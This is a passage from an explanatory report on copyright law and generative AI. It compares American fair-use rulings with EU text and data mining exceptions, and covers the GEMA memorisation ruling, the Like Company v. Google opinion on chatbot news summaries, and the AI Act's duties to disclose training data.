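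Even if he is right, the evidence will be hard to produce. If Meta had left out these thirteen authors' books, Llama would have generated much the same novels, so their books caused almost none of the harm. Courts can partly get around this problem because the Supreme Court tells them to ask what would happen if everyone behaved as the defendant did. An author would still have to show that AI novels take sales from human ones, and that models trained without copyrighted books would take fewer sales.

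Bibas counted lost fees from licensing training data as market harm, while Alsup and Chhabria did not. The Copyright Alliance says the loss is real because robust licensing markets now exist. This argument may do better in New York, where the appeals court counted lost licence fees in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) because publishers had already set up a workable way to sell permission to photocopy journal articles. Each licence an AI company signs makes the market for training data more like the one in that case.

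### The cases still to be decided

The most important pending case is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is overseeing about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, brought by the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others. Both sides have asked him to decide on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November 2026. The publishers say the case covers 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If a court counted each as a separate registered work, the normal minimum for statutory damages would total $8.1 billion. The number of works would probably be lower, because the statute counts all the parts of a compilation as one work.

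Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee heard the fair-use arguments on 21 October without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to the defence that day and suggested that AI-written "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She was apparently still considering the question in early December.

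### How the European exceptions work

EU law starts from the opposite end. Any copy of a protected work, even a temporary one, needs either permission or an exception that the legislature has written down. For training, the relevant exceptions are Articles 3 and 4 of the Copyright Directive. A developer who wants to use them can go through these steps:

1. **Is it text and data mining?** The directive defines this as automated analysis of text and data in digital form to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.
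2. **Is there lawful access?** A purchase, a subscription or a page that its owner has put freely on the web will do. A pirated copy will not.
3. **Who is copying, and why?** Article 3 is the research exception, which no opt-out can override. A contract that forbids the mining has no effect either. Researchers may also keep the copies, stored securely, to verify their results. A research body loses the exception if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.
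4. **Has the rightholder opted out?** This matters only under Article 4, the exception for everyone else. An opt-out for a work online has to be machine-readable, but for a printed book a statement or a contract can be enough.
5. **How long does the developer keep the copies?** Under Article 4, only as long as the mining requires.

A developer that passes these steps does not have to pay the author. The exception applies without a case-by-case assessment of harm to the author's market, although the directive requires that its exceptions not unreasonably prejudice rightholders.

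Rightholders and developers still dispute whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. Rightholders say that legislators had statistical research in mind, and that a model learns how authors write as well as facts about their texts. Developers point to the word "patterns" in the legal definition of mining, which describes fairly well what a model extracts. The AI Act supports the developers' reading, because it requires them to have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, and this would make little sense if that article didn't cover training. An Advocate General has given an opinion on training in the Court of Justice's first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher brought against Google over chatbot answers.

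### Kneschke v. LAION: is a dataset covered?

LAION, a German non-profit, published a free dataset of nearly six billion image links with descriptions, which companies then used to train image generators. LAION downloaded the pictures to check that each description matched its picture. One, by the photographer Robert Kneschke, came from a stock photo website whose terms prohibited automated programs.

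Kneschke lost in the Hamburg Regional Court in September 2024. The court applied the research exception, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. It reasoned that creating a dataset is a step towards knowledge and that LAION gave its dataset away free, even if companies later profited from it. The judges added that a reservation in ordinary English was probably machine-readable, since software can now interpret English. That remark alarmed developers because it would have turned millions of pages of terms and conditions into opt-outs.

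The Hamburg appeals court upheld the result in December 2025 but took a different view of opt-outs. It found that LAION could rely on Article 4 as well as the research exception. The photo website's terms were not a valid opt-out because Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably interpret them in 2021, when LAION made its copy. On this view, the same terms could be a valid opt-out for later copies if software could reliably interpret them by then. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

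The case concerns the making of a dataset, and the parties did not ask the court whether training on it is lawful. The case also shows a weakness in Article 3, because a company that could not have copied reserved pictures itself can benefit from a non-profit's dataset, though it still needs its own exception for any copies it makes in the EU.

### GEMA v. OpenAI: is a memorised song a copy?

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, software repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in each text. This usually teaches the model general habits of language. But if a text appears on hundreds of websites, as popular lyrics do, the model may learn the exact sequence of words, a result researchers call *memorisation*.

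A model can recite a text reliably only if it gives each correct next token a probability close to 100%. For a song of 200 tokens, a model that gives each correct token a 90% chance recites the whole song about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per token, it succeeds about 13% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 82%. A model that regularly recites a song when asked has therefore learned that particular song, not just the general patterns of songs.

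GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT produced the lyrics in response to simple requests, even with web search switched off. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they ask the chatbot to write.

The Munich Regional Court ruled mainly for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), and that probabilities spread across many parameters can still be a copy. The court held that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because it covers copies made for analysis, and lyrics that stay in the finished model no longer serve that purpose. It also found that ChatGPT's answers to users infringed copyright and held OpenAI responsible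 for them. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

The Munich court's idea of a copy seems sound, since an MP3 file is a copy of a song even though it contains only numbers. But a model uses the same parameters for every text, so no one can point to the part that holds a song or easily delete it. The court's view also has much harsher consequences for developers than a ban on reciting lyrics would. A filter can stop a chatbot from printing a song, but the copy stays in the model, and on the court's reasoning every new copy of the model would infringe again.

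A week earlier, the High Court in London, which no longer has to follow EU law, held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs because it did not store them. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, since the Munich court had proof that the model in its case could reproduce the works.

American judges have largely avoided the question. Alsup assumed that Claude had memorised books, but a filter kept the text from users. The 50-word limit helped Meta in Kadrey, but that finding covered only the thirteen authors' books. In 2025 researchers from Stanford, Cornell and elsewhere tested one of Meta's models on the first Harry Potter novel. For about 42% of the book, the model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly. J. K. Rowling would have had a stronger case on this point than the Kadrey plaintiffs.

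### One novel under both laws

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on millions of texts, including a novel. It might buy the paperback and scan it, or download it from a pirate site, and it might do this in California or in Germany.

| | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Bought and scanned | Fair under Bartz; under Kadrey, the author could win with proof of dilution | Probably lawful and free of charge, unless the publisher has opted out |
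| Taken from a pirate site | Keeping it infringes under Bartz; under Kadrey, the answer depends on the training | Infringes, because there was no lawful access |
| The finished model can recite it | Unsettled; printing long passages for users probably infringes | The model contains a copy, under GEMA |
| Typical compensation | $750 to $150,000, if registered in time | Usually what a licence would have cost |

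In Germany, the result for the purchased novel may depend on one sentence on the copyright page. Since 2024, Penguin Random House has printed a notice in its books that reserves them from mining under Article 4. If the paperback has such a notice, the company needs a licence, and if not, it probably doesn't. There is some doubt about whether the exception covers the scan, because the directive refers to analysing text in digital form and a paperback is not digital. A university can buy the same paperback and mine it for research even if it has the notice. In California the notice doesn't have this effect, because fair use needs no permission.

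Training on a pirated novel is clearly illegal in Germany, for universities as well as companies. But if the author sues, a German court will probably base damages on an estimated licence fee, which for one novel is unlikely to cover much of the cost of the lawsuit. The law is less certain in California, but an author there could collect far more, and an American class action lets half a million authors share the same lawyers.

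### Is America permissive and Europe strict?

European law is stricter than American law when a company trains a model on a lawfully bought book with an opt-out printed inside it. It will also be stricter on models that have memorised their training data if other European courts follow the Munich court. It is clearly stricter on training with pirated sources.

In other respects the claim is wrong. EU law lets a company copy any lawfully accessible work whose rightsholder has not opted out, for profit and without paying, and the company does not have to persuade a judge that the copying is fair. It also gives researchers a right to copy that publishers cannot take away. The United States has no such statute, and the only appeals court to rule on AI training rejected the fair use defence. The largest payment so far came from an American case that the developer had partly won. Two judges in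 California took a permissive view of training, but the American system as a whole is better described as risky, and rich companies can bear that risk more easily than small ones.

Europe's stricter rules also have a geographical limit. Copyright law applies where the copying takes place, so a company that trains in Virginia makes its training copies under American law, even if it sells the chatbot in Berlin. The Munich ruling would still apply to copies of the finished model in Germany, but the opt-out would not by itself apply to the training.

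### Courts or legislators

The White House wants American courts to decide whether training AI on copyrighted material is legal. Its legislative framework of March 2026 says that such training does not violate copyright law, but acknowledges that others disagree. It invites Congress to consider ways for rightholders to license their works collectively, but without saying when a licence is required.

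The Justice Department then gave Judge Stein the administration's opinion in a statement of 1 September, apparently the government's first direct intervention in these cases, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The department argues that licence fees would weaken national security and help foreign competitors. It also argues that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, which would mostly go to old media companies with large archives. The concern about small developers is serious, since few startups could have paid $1.5 billion. But this is an argument about what the law should be, which Stein does not have to follow, and it comes from a government that has asked Congress not to decide.

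In Europe, the pressure for change comes from the European Parliament. In March 2026 it adopted a non-binding resolution, by 460 votes to 71, asking for fair payment to rightholders and an itemised list of the protected works that a developer has used. Parliament wants EU copyright rules to apply to every generative model on the European market, wherever the training took place. It also rejected a flat fee that would let companies train on everything.

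The Commission has been more cautious. It has said since 2023 that the existing exceptions cover AI, and in December 2025 it asked the public which opt-out signals developers should have to respect. Specifying those signals would improve the present system without replacing it. The directive requires the Commission to review it, but no earlier than 7 June 2026, and any new directive would take years to reach national law. Until then, an opt-out protects authors only against future copying and does not remove their work from models already trained on it.

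## Chatbot answers built from news pages

A chatbot's training data does not cover the latest news, so to answer questions about it, the chatbot searches the web and summarizes a few of the pages it finds. News publishers object because a reader who has the summary may never visit the page. This complaint has reached the EU's Court of Justice through a Hungarian lawsuit, *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25), and American publishers have taken theirs to courts in New York and Washington.

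### How retrieval differs from training

Training stops at a cut-off date, after which the model learns nothing new. *Retrieval* happens later, each time a user asks something that calls for fresh information. Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, describe it roughly like this:

1. The user's question and the earlier conversation go into the *context window*, the model's temporary working memory.
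2. A search component looks for relevant pages and picks out the most useful passages.
3. The software adds those passages to the context window.
4. The model writes an answer based on both the passages and its own parameters.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and Google calls it grounding. The retrieved passages do not change the model. The song lyrics in the GEMA case came from ChatGPT's parameters, whereas a news summary usually comes from a page the software fetched seconds earlier. An author's opt-out from training therefore doesn't necessarily stop a chatbot from retrieving the same page to answer a question.

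### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several free Hungarian news websites funded by advertising. In July 2023 one of them, Balaton Környéke, published a 579-word article about Kozsó, a pop singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot to summarize the article, naming the website. Bonadio and colleagues write that the publisher made the request, while Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, attributes it to an unknown user.

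Gemini produced a detailed summary but made up some of it. It described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article did not mention a pool, and one of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Bonadio and colleagues nevertheless write that the summary "accurately recapitulated the key information", which is hard to reconcile with Rijo's account.

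Like Company sued in Budapest over Google's use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. It claimed that Google had used them to train Gemini and had reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. According to Nasz Dziennik's *UE/ Opinia rzecznika TSUE* (2026), the company argued that the dolphin summary was so thorough that users had no reason to visit its site, and that it lost traffic and advertising income as a result. Courthouse News reports that Google replied at the hearing that chatbots generate new text and do not retrieve stored articles. This fairly describes a model working from its parameters, but chatbots that use retrieval do fetch articles.

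The Hungarian court suspended the case in April 2025 and put four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

### The press publishers' right

Like Company bases its claim on Article 15 of the Copyright Directive rather than on copyright in its articles. Since 2019, Article 15 has given press publishers a right of their own. Newspapers often print work by freelancers and agencies, so they used to have trouble proving that they owned the copyright in every piece a search engine or news aggregator had copied. Under Article 15, they only have to show that they published the pieces.

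The right belongs to publishers established in the EU. A commercial internet service needs the publisher's permission to reproduce a press publication online or make it available to the public online. Publishers must give authors an appropriate share of the income. The right lasts two years, counted from the 1 January after publication, so protection for the dolphin article ended at the end of 2025.

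The EU press publishers' right has deliberate exceptions. Anyone may link to an article or use "individual words or very short extracts" from it, and individuals may share articles privately and non-commercially. Legislators allowed extracts with the headlines and snippets in search results in mind, but they didn't define "very short".

### What the Advocate General said about training

In most important cases, an independent adviser called an advocate general proposes a solution before the judges deliberate. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) appeared on 3 November and runs to about 240 numbered points because he also discussed questions he thought the Court should not answer.

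Those two questions were about training. The Court only answers questions that a national judge needs answered to decide the case, and Szpunar considered these hypothetical for two reasons. First, nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Bonadio and colleagues add that the version in question had a cut-off of February 2023, five months before the dolphin article appeared. Second, in his view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so Article 15 would not apply to it.

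He went on to discuss training "for the sake of completeness", and warned that some of these views were provisional:

- **Training outside the EU.** Like Company argued that the location of the servers should not matter, since companies could otherwise escape European law by moving them. Szpunar treats this as a separate question from whether training is lawful at all. If the judges follow his advice on admissibility, they will leave it open.
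- **Copies.** He accepts that training involves reproducing works, which Bonadio and colleagues deny. He examines the finished model separately from the copies made before and during training, as the Munich court did in the GEMA case.
- **The text and data mining exception.** As a rule, it permits training on protected works. He also applied the "three-step test", under which an exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice rightholders. He found that the test does not call for a narrower reading.

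The last view favors developers, though they still need lawful access and must respect opt-outs. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar's reading of lawful access also rules out bypassing technical protection. He accepts robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, as an opt-out. Even a sentence in the terms of use could count if current crawlers reliably understand it, which is close to what the Hamburg appeals court held in the LAION case.

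Szpunar concedes that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce the income from it. But he thinks that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs and that copyright does not protect anyone from competition as such. His view of competition is closer to Judge Alsup's than to Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution.

### When retrieval and answers infringe

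Szpunar advised the Court to focus on the chatbot's answers. He considers retrieval an online use of the articles, so the press publishers' right applies to it. Whether Google has infringed the right depends on how the chatbot obtained the articles and what it did with their text.

A chatbot may have to copy an article briefly to retrieve and process it. That copy can infringe copyright if the chatbot obtained it unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or an effective block on scraping (automated copying), but the copy alone is not a problem if the page was freely accessible. On this reasoning, a chatbot that gets around a paywall infringes even if its answer contains only facts.

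**The answer as a reproduction.** The right protects an article's form of expression but not the facts in it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), an answer reproduces the article if it recognisably reuses so much of that form that the user no longer needs the original. Rijo notes that paraphrasing does not automatically keep a chatbot within the law.

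The right to make the article available to the public is a separate right, and a single close paraphrase generally does not infringe it. The article's expression must be systematically recognisable in the answers users get when they ask about the subject.

The right does not cover facts because it is meant to protect the publisher's investment in producing an article, and Szpunar did not want it to become a monopoly on the news. This limit is sensible, since otherwise the first newspaper to report a resignation could stop everyone else from mentioning it. But it does not address much of the publishers' complaint. Most people who ask about Kozsó's dolphins want to know what he is planning, and they can learn that from a plain list of facts. Gemini would infringe by copying the article's best sentences but not by listing its facts, even though the list gives people no more reason to visit the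 website than the copied sentences would.

Google and its supporters also made arguments about responsibility and consent. Bonadio and colleagues say that the user who asks for a summary is responsible for it. Szpunar holds the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to prevent it credibly and effectively. Szpunar's rule seems better, because users can't know how closely a summary will follow the original.

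Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly consent to chatbots using them. Szpunar rejected this. Google's crawlers collect pages for both its search engine and its chatbot, and he noted that blocking them may affect how a website appears in search results. Leaving articles open therefore doesn't show that a publisher agreed to their use by the chatbot.

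Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) gives an incomplete account. The adviser, Szpunar, also thought Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures, and the dolphin summary, the only example the publisher Like Company produced, apparently doesn't meet his test for infringement. Like Company could therefore lose its case even if the court agrees that a chatbot can infringe publishers' rights.

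### How much the opinion counts

The opinion does not bind the Court. The judges often follow their advocates general but can reject the whole analysis, and they will probably say much less about training than Szpunar did. They have begun deliberating but have not set a date for the judgment. Courthouse News expected it several months after the opinion, which would put it in 2027. The Budapest court will then apply the judgment to the facts, and courts in other member states will have to follow the Court's interpretation.

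Italy lets its communications regulator set a fair payment when a publisher and an online service cannot agree on one. Meta challenged the system, and in May 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union largely followed Advocate General Szpunar's opinion that EU law can allow it. On 19 November he gave another opinion on Article 15, this time about a similar Belgian law. According to the Court's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers reusing an article that is already online a separate act that needs the publisher's permission. In his view, a state may supervise negotiations and make online services hand over the data needed to work out a price. But the publisher must be able to refuse permission or grant it free of charge, and neither side can be forced to sign an agreement.

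### The critics

Szpunar believes his interpretation gives publishers "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disputes this. He counts 34 statements in Szpunar's opinion about market matters such as prices, licences, traffic or bargaining, and finds that 18 of them cite no source. He adds that five competition authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020, and that the opinion cites none of them.

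As Schrepel says, a missing citation doesn't make a statement wrong. His better argument uses Szpunar's reasoning on consent. If a publisher that blocks Google's crawlers risks its place in search results, it can't easily refuse a bad offer, whereas Google can because it loses very little if one regional news site disappears from its answers. The two passages, eight points apart in the opinion, are difficult to reconcile.

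The objection is strongest against Google. A publisher loses much less by blocking a chatbot company that has no search engine of its own, so Szpunar may be right about those companies. Supervised negotiations like those in Italy or Belgium might also help small publishers, but they cannot force Google to use or pay for anyone's articles.

Two other criticisms predate the opinion and concern the case itself. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, called the Hungarian court's questions factually "murky" in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*. The questions mixed up chatbots, language models and search engines, and treated training and answers as the same thing. Szpunar's opinion separates training from answers, which clears up much of the confusion. The society also feared that a hasty judgment would push Europe towards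 a "licensing economy", in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a service and creators still have no say and no fair share. Szpunar's opinion reduces that risk for training, which would usually need no licence, but less so for retrieval, where large companies can more easily afford agreements with publishers.

Bonadio, Guadamuz and four other academics, whose research Google funded, argue for a narrower right. They say summaries that paraphrase an article within "very short extracts" fall outside Article 15 and do not reach a new public. They also support fair payment for creators, but through other mechanisms.

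The argument about extracts is still weak. A summary that states only facts in new words doesn't need the exception for very short extracts, and one that follows an article's wording for several paragraphs is too long to qualify. The disagreement matters mostly for answers of a sentence or two that keep a distinctive phrase. In ordinary copyright law, the Court has held that even eleven words can be a reproduction if they are original enough (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Nobody knows yet whether it will be as strict about press publications.

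### What American publishers use instead

The United States has no press publishers' right. The US Copyright Office advised against creating one in 2022, partly because American publishers already have considerable protection under ordinary copyright. Employers own the copyright in what their staff write, so a newspaper usually holds the rights to most of its articles. It has to register them before it can sue, and since 2024 it has been able to register a month of updates to a news website in one application.

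Courts in New York have a fairly long history with companies that summarise or excerpt the news:

- In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), an appeals court ruled against a company that sold English "abstracts" of Japanese business news. Many of them followed the original articles' structure and wording so closely that they were little more than translations.
- In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a trial judge rejected the fair use defence of a service that sent its clients excerpts from news articles. Clients clicked through to fewer than one article in a thousand.
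- In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the appeals court allowed Google to show snippets of scanned books, because they helped readers find a book and could not replace it.

The courts in these cases drew a distinction close to Szpunar's, since they also asked whether the reader still had a reason to go to the original.

Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post sued the AI search company Perplexity in October 2024. They say it copies their articles into an index and gives users answers that sometimes repeat the articles word for word. Perplexity had advertised that its users could "skip the links", which makes it harder for the company to argue that it sends readers to publishers. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, but she ruled only on where the publishers could sue. The New York Times and the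 Chicago Tribune filed their own suits against Perplexity that December.

Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and The Guardian, sued the Canadian developer Cohere in February 2025. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the part of the claim about summaries, arguing that copyright does not protect facts. Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025. She found it plausible that some summaries had copied the articles' expression as well as their facts, because they followed the originals' structure and style.

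Seven months earlier Judge Stein, who is overseeing the OpenAI cases, had dismissed a similar claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom. ChatGPT's summaries of its articles were short lists of points that differed from the originals in tone, length and sentence structure. The two decisions are compatible, and together they show fairly well how closely a summary must follow an article for the publisher to have a valid claim. Neither judge decided whether the summaries were fair use.

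The rulings that favoured Anthropic and Meta on training are of limited help to companies that claim fair use for news summaries, because nobody in those cases had shown that the models gave users substitutes for the plaintiffs' books. In its May 2025 report, the Copyright Office considers retrieval less likely to be transformative than training when its purpose is to give users summaries or shortened versions of the retrieved articles.

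### Invented articles, hot news and search monopolies

American publishers have added other claims, some of which cover harm that Article 15 does not. Dow Jones and the Cohere plaintiffs invoke trademark law because chatbots sometimes attribute invented text to real newspapers. In one example from the Cohere complaint, a chatbot using a Guardian article about survivors of the attack on the Nova music festival in Israel confused the attack with a mass shooting in Nova Scotia. Judge McMahon let this claim go ahead too. If Gemini had attributed its invented dolphin pool to an American newspaper, the newspaper could make a similar argument. Under Szpunar's test, an invented detail makes an answer less likely to infringe, because the detail did not come from the article.

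The closest American equivalent to a right in news itself is the tort of *hot news misappropriation*. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1918, in a case against a rival agency that was taking the Associated Press's war reports and selling them as its own. Later courts have narrowed it to very little, because federal copyright law preempts most state claims about copying. In April 2025, Judge Stein dismissed as preempted the misappropriation claims of The New York Times and several other newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft.

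Federal law also forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a work. A paywall can qualify, but in December 2025 Judge Stein held that a robots.txt file does not, comparing it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. In the European Union, a publisher can use the same file to exclude its website from the text and data mining exception.

| What the chatbot does | Under Szpunar's opinion | Under American law |
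|---|---|---|
| States facts from an open page in its own words | Lawful | The answer is lawful; the copy behind it may need a fair use defence |
| Paraphrases the page so closely that nobody needs to read it | Infringes the press publishers' right | May infringe copyright, unless it is fair use |
| Gets round a paywall and states the facts | The copy infringes | Probably breaks the rule on circumvention |
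| Attributes an invented story to a newspaper | Not a matter for Article 15 | Possible trademark claim |

Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google under antitrust law in September 2025 over AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. A federal judge in another case had already found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Penske says that Google uses this power to make publishers supply material for its summaries if they want to appear in search results. Google answers that the summaries make search more useful and send traffic to a wider range of websites. Penske has to prove that Google abused its market power, which is expensive and slow, but it does not have to show that Google copied any of its sentences. Its theory could therefore cover the purely factual summaries that copyright law permits in both the United States and the European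 Union.

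## Disclosing training data, and Europe's reach beyond its borders

To sue over AI training, an author has to know that a developer copied her book, and usually only the developer can tell her. The EU and California therefore require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU also requires developers to have a copyright policy and expects them to follow it even when they train their models outside the EU.

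### Two duties for model providers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must cover identifying and respecting opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the article's other duties but not from these two. Both duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

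Quintais (2025) points out in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that an organisation that only compiles datasets, such as LAION, is not a model provider and so would have no duties under Article 53. He also finds it unclear whether providers must fully comply with their copyright policy, make reasonable efforts to comply, or merely have one. He thinks the wording requires at least some compliance, which seems right, since a provider that ignores its own policy is not respecting opt-outs.

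### The summary, field by field

Providers have to use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training and all material, whether or not it is protected by copyright. It leaves out pages that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question, unless the model learns from them, so a newspaper can't tell from a completed template whether a chatbot is summarising its articles.

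| Section | What the provider must state | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model versions, any model it builds on, release date, languages, latest date of the data, amount of each kind of media | Exact amounts; it picks one of three ranges |
| Public datasets | Name of and link to each "large" one | Names of smaller ones |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has any, and for which media | Licensors, works and prices |
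| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known | All other names |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour; dates; types of site; a list of domains | Smaller domains, individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it trained on prompts or on data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it | How much it used |
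| Other sources | A description, for example of books it scanned | Titles |
| Opt-outs | Which signals it and its dataset suppliers respected | |
| Illegal content | General measures for avoiding or removing it | Trade secrets and internal practices |

The ranges are wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it could have been trained on ten thousand times as much text as another.

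A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets the provider used for that kind of media. Datasets that matter a great deal to authors can fall below this threshold. Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, contains about 100 gigabytes of text. A provider that trained on 5 terabytes of public text datasets would not have to name Books3, because Books3 would be only 2% of the total.

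A provider ranks the domains it scraped itself by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a crawler collected material from ten million domains, a large company would have to list a million of them and a startup only a thousand. A national newspaper would probably appear on both lists, but an illustrator's website with 200 drawings might well appear on neither. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

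The domain list also excludes ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. A provider only has to name and link to these collections. That can still be useful, because anyone who knows which of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots the provider used can search the public index for a domain.

The Commission defends these limits as a way to balance disclosure against trade secrets, which the Act directs it to protect. It asks for little about licensed data on the grounds that the rightholders are parties to the contracts. A publisher that signs a licence is a party, but the authors whose books it licensed may not be. Open Future, an advocacy group, had drafted its own template. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complains that the Commission kept that template's categories but required less detail, for example by replacing exact amounts with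 ranges.

### What the published summaries reveal

For most of the first year, the largest developers did not publish summaries. By March 2026, researchers had found only four providers that had, all with small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI were among those that had not.

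Many AI providers published a summary of their training data just before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the summaries mostly Cs for transparency and grades between C- and D for usefulness. The grades depend on the lab's own scoring, but the gaps it describes are easy to check.

If the illustrator wanted to know whether AI companies trained on the drawings on her website, she would first have trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from its model documentation. The lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google published one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that often show differences between models.

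Then she would look for her domain, but none of the providers had listed the websites they crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version, so its index would be of little help. Mistral did not name its crawler, so she could not block it by name. Some statements were too vague to rely on. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain point, and Microsoft that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse material, even though the summary appeared after the Grok affair.

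A summary that follows the template at least shows her what kinds of websites a company scraped, when, and which opt-out signals it respects. This can help her keep her drawings out of future models. It will rarely prove that a company has already copied them, and she still has the burden of proof in court, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out. The society also warns that the disclosures could expose providers to legal claims. If a European summary names a pirated collection, an American plaintiff could use it as evidence, with up to $150,000 per work at stake. Companies therefore have a strong reason to be vague.

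### The code's copyright chapter

The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, almost a year before its separate code on labelling. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to:

- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and put somebody in charge of it;
- crawl only lawfully accessible content, which means not getting round paywalls and avoiding websites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent infringers;
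- obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs;
- take steps to prevent their models from reproducing protected works, and forbid infringing uses in their terms;
- name a contact for rightholders and deal with their complaints.

Under an earlier draft, signatories were also supposed to check whether datasets collected by others respected opt-outs, but the final version left this out. This check would have mattered to the illustrator because companies can get her drawings from a dataset without visiting her website.

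robots.txt has a similar weakness because it protects a location and not a work. If a fan copies a drawing to a forum, the artist's robots.txt file has no effect there. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission is finishing a study of a central register of opt-outs based on digital fingerprints. Software could then recognise a reserved drawing wherever it appeared. The register would have to be able to deal with false claims of ownership, and artists would have to know that it exists.

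The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the copyright rules. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that three signatories had released new models in the EU without adequate summaries.

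### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that the Office had been very cooperative until then. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

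The Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. It chose companies that had not published a summary or had not answered its informal questions. A company that does not reply can expect a second request and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

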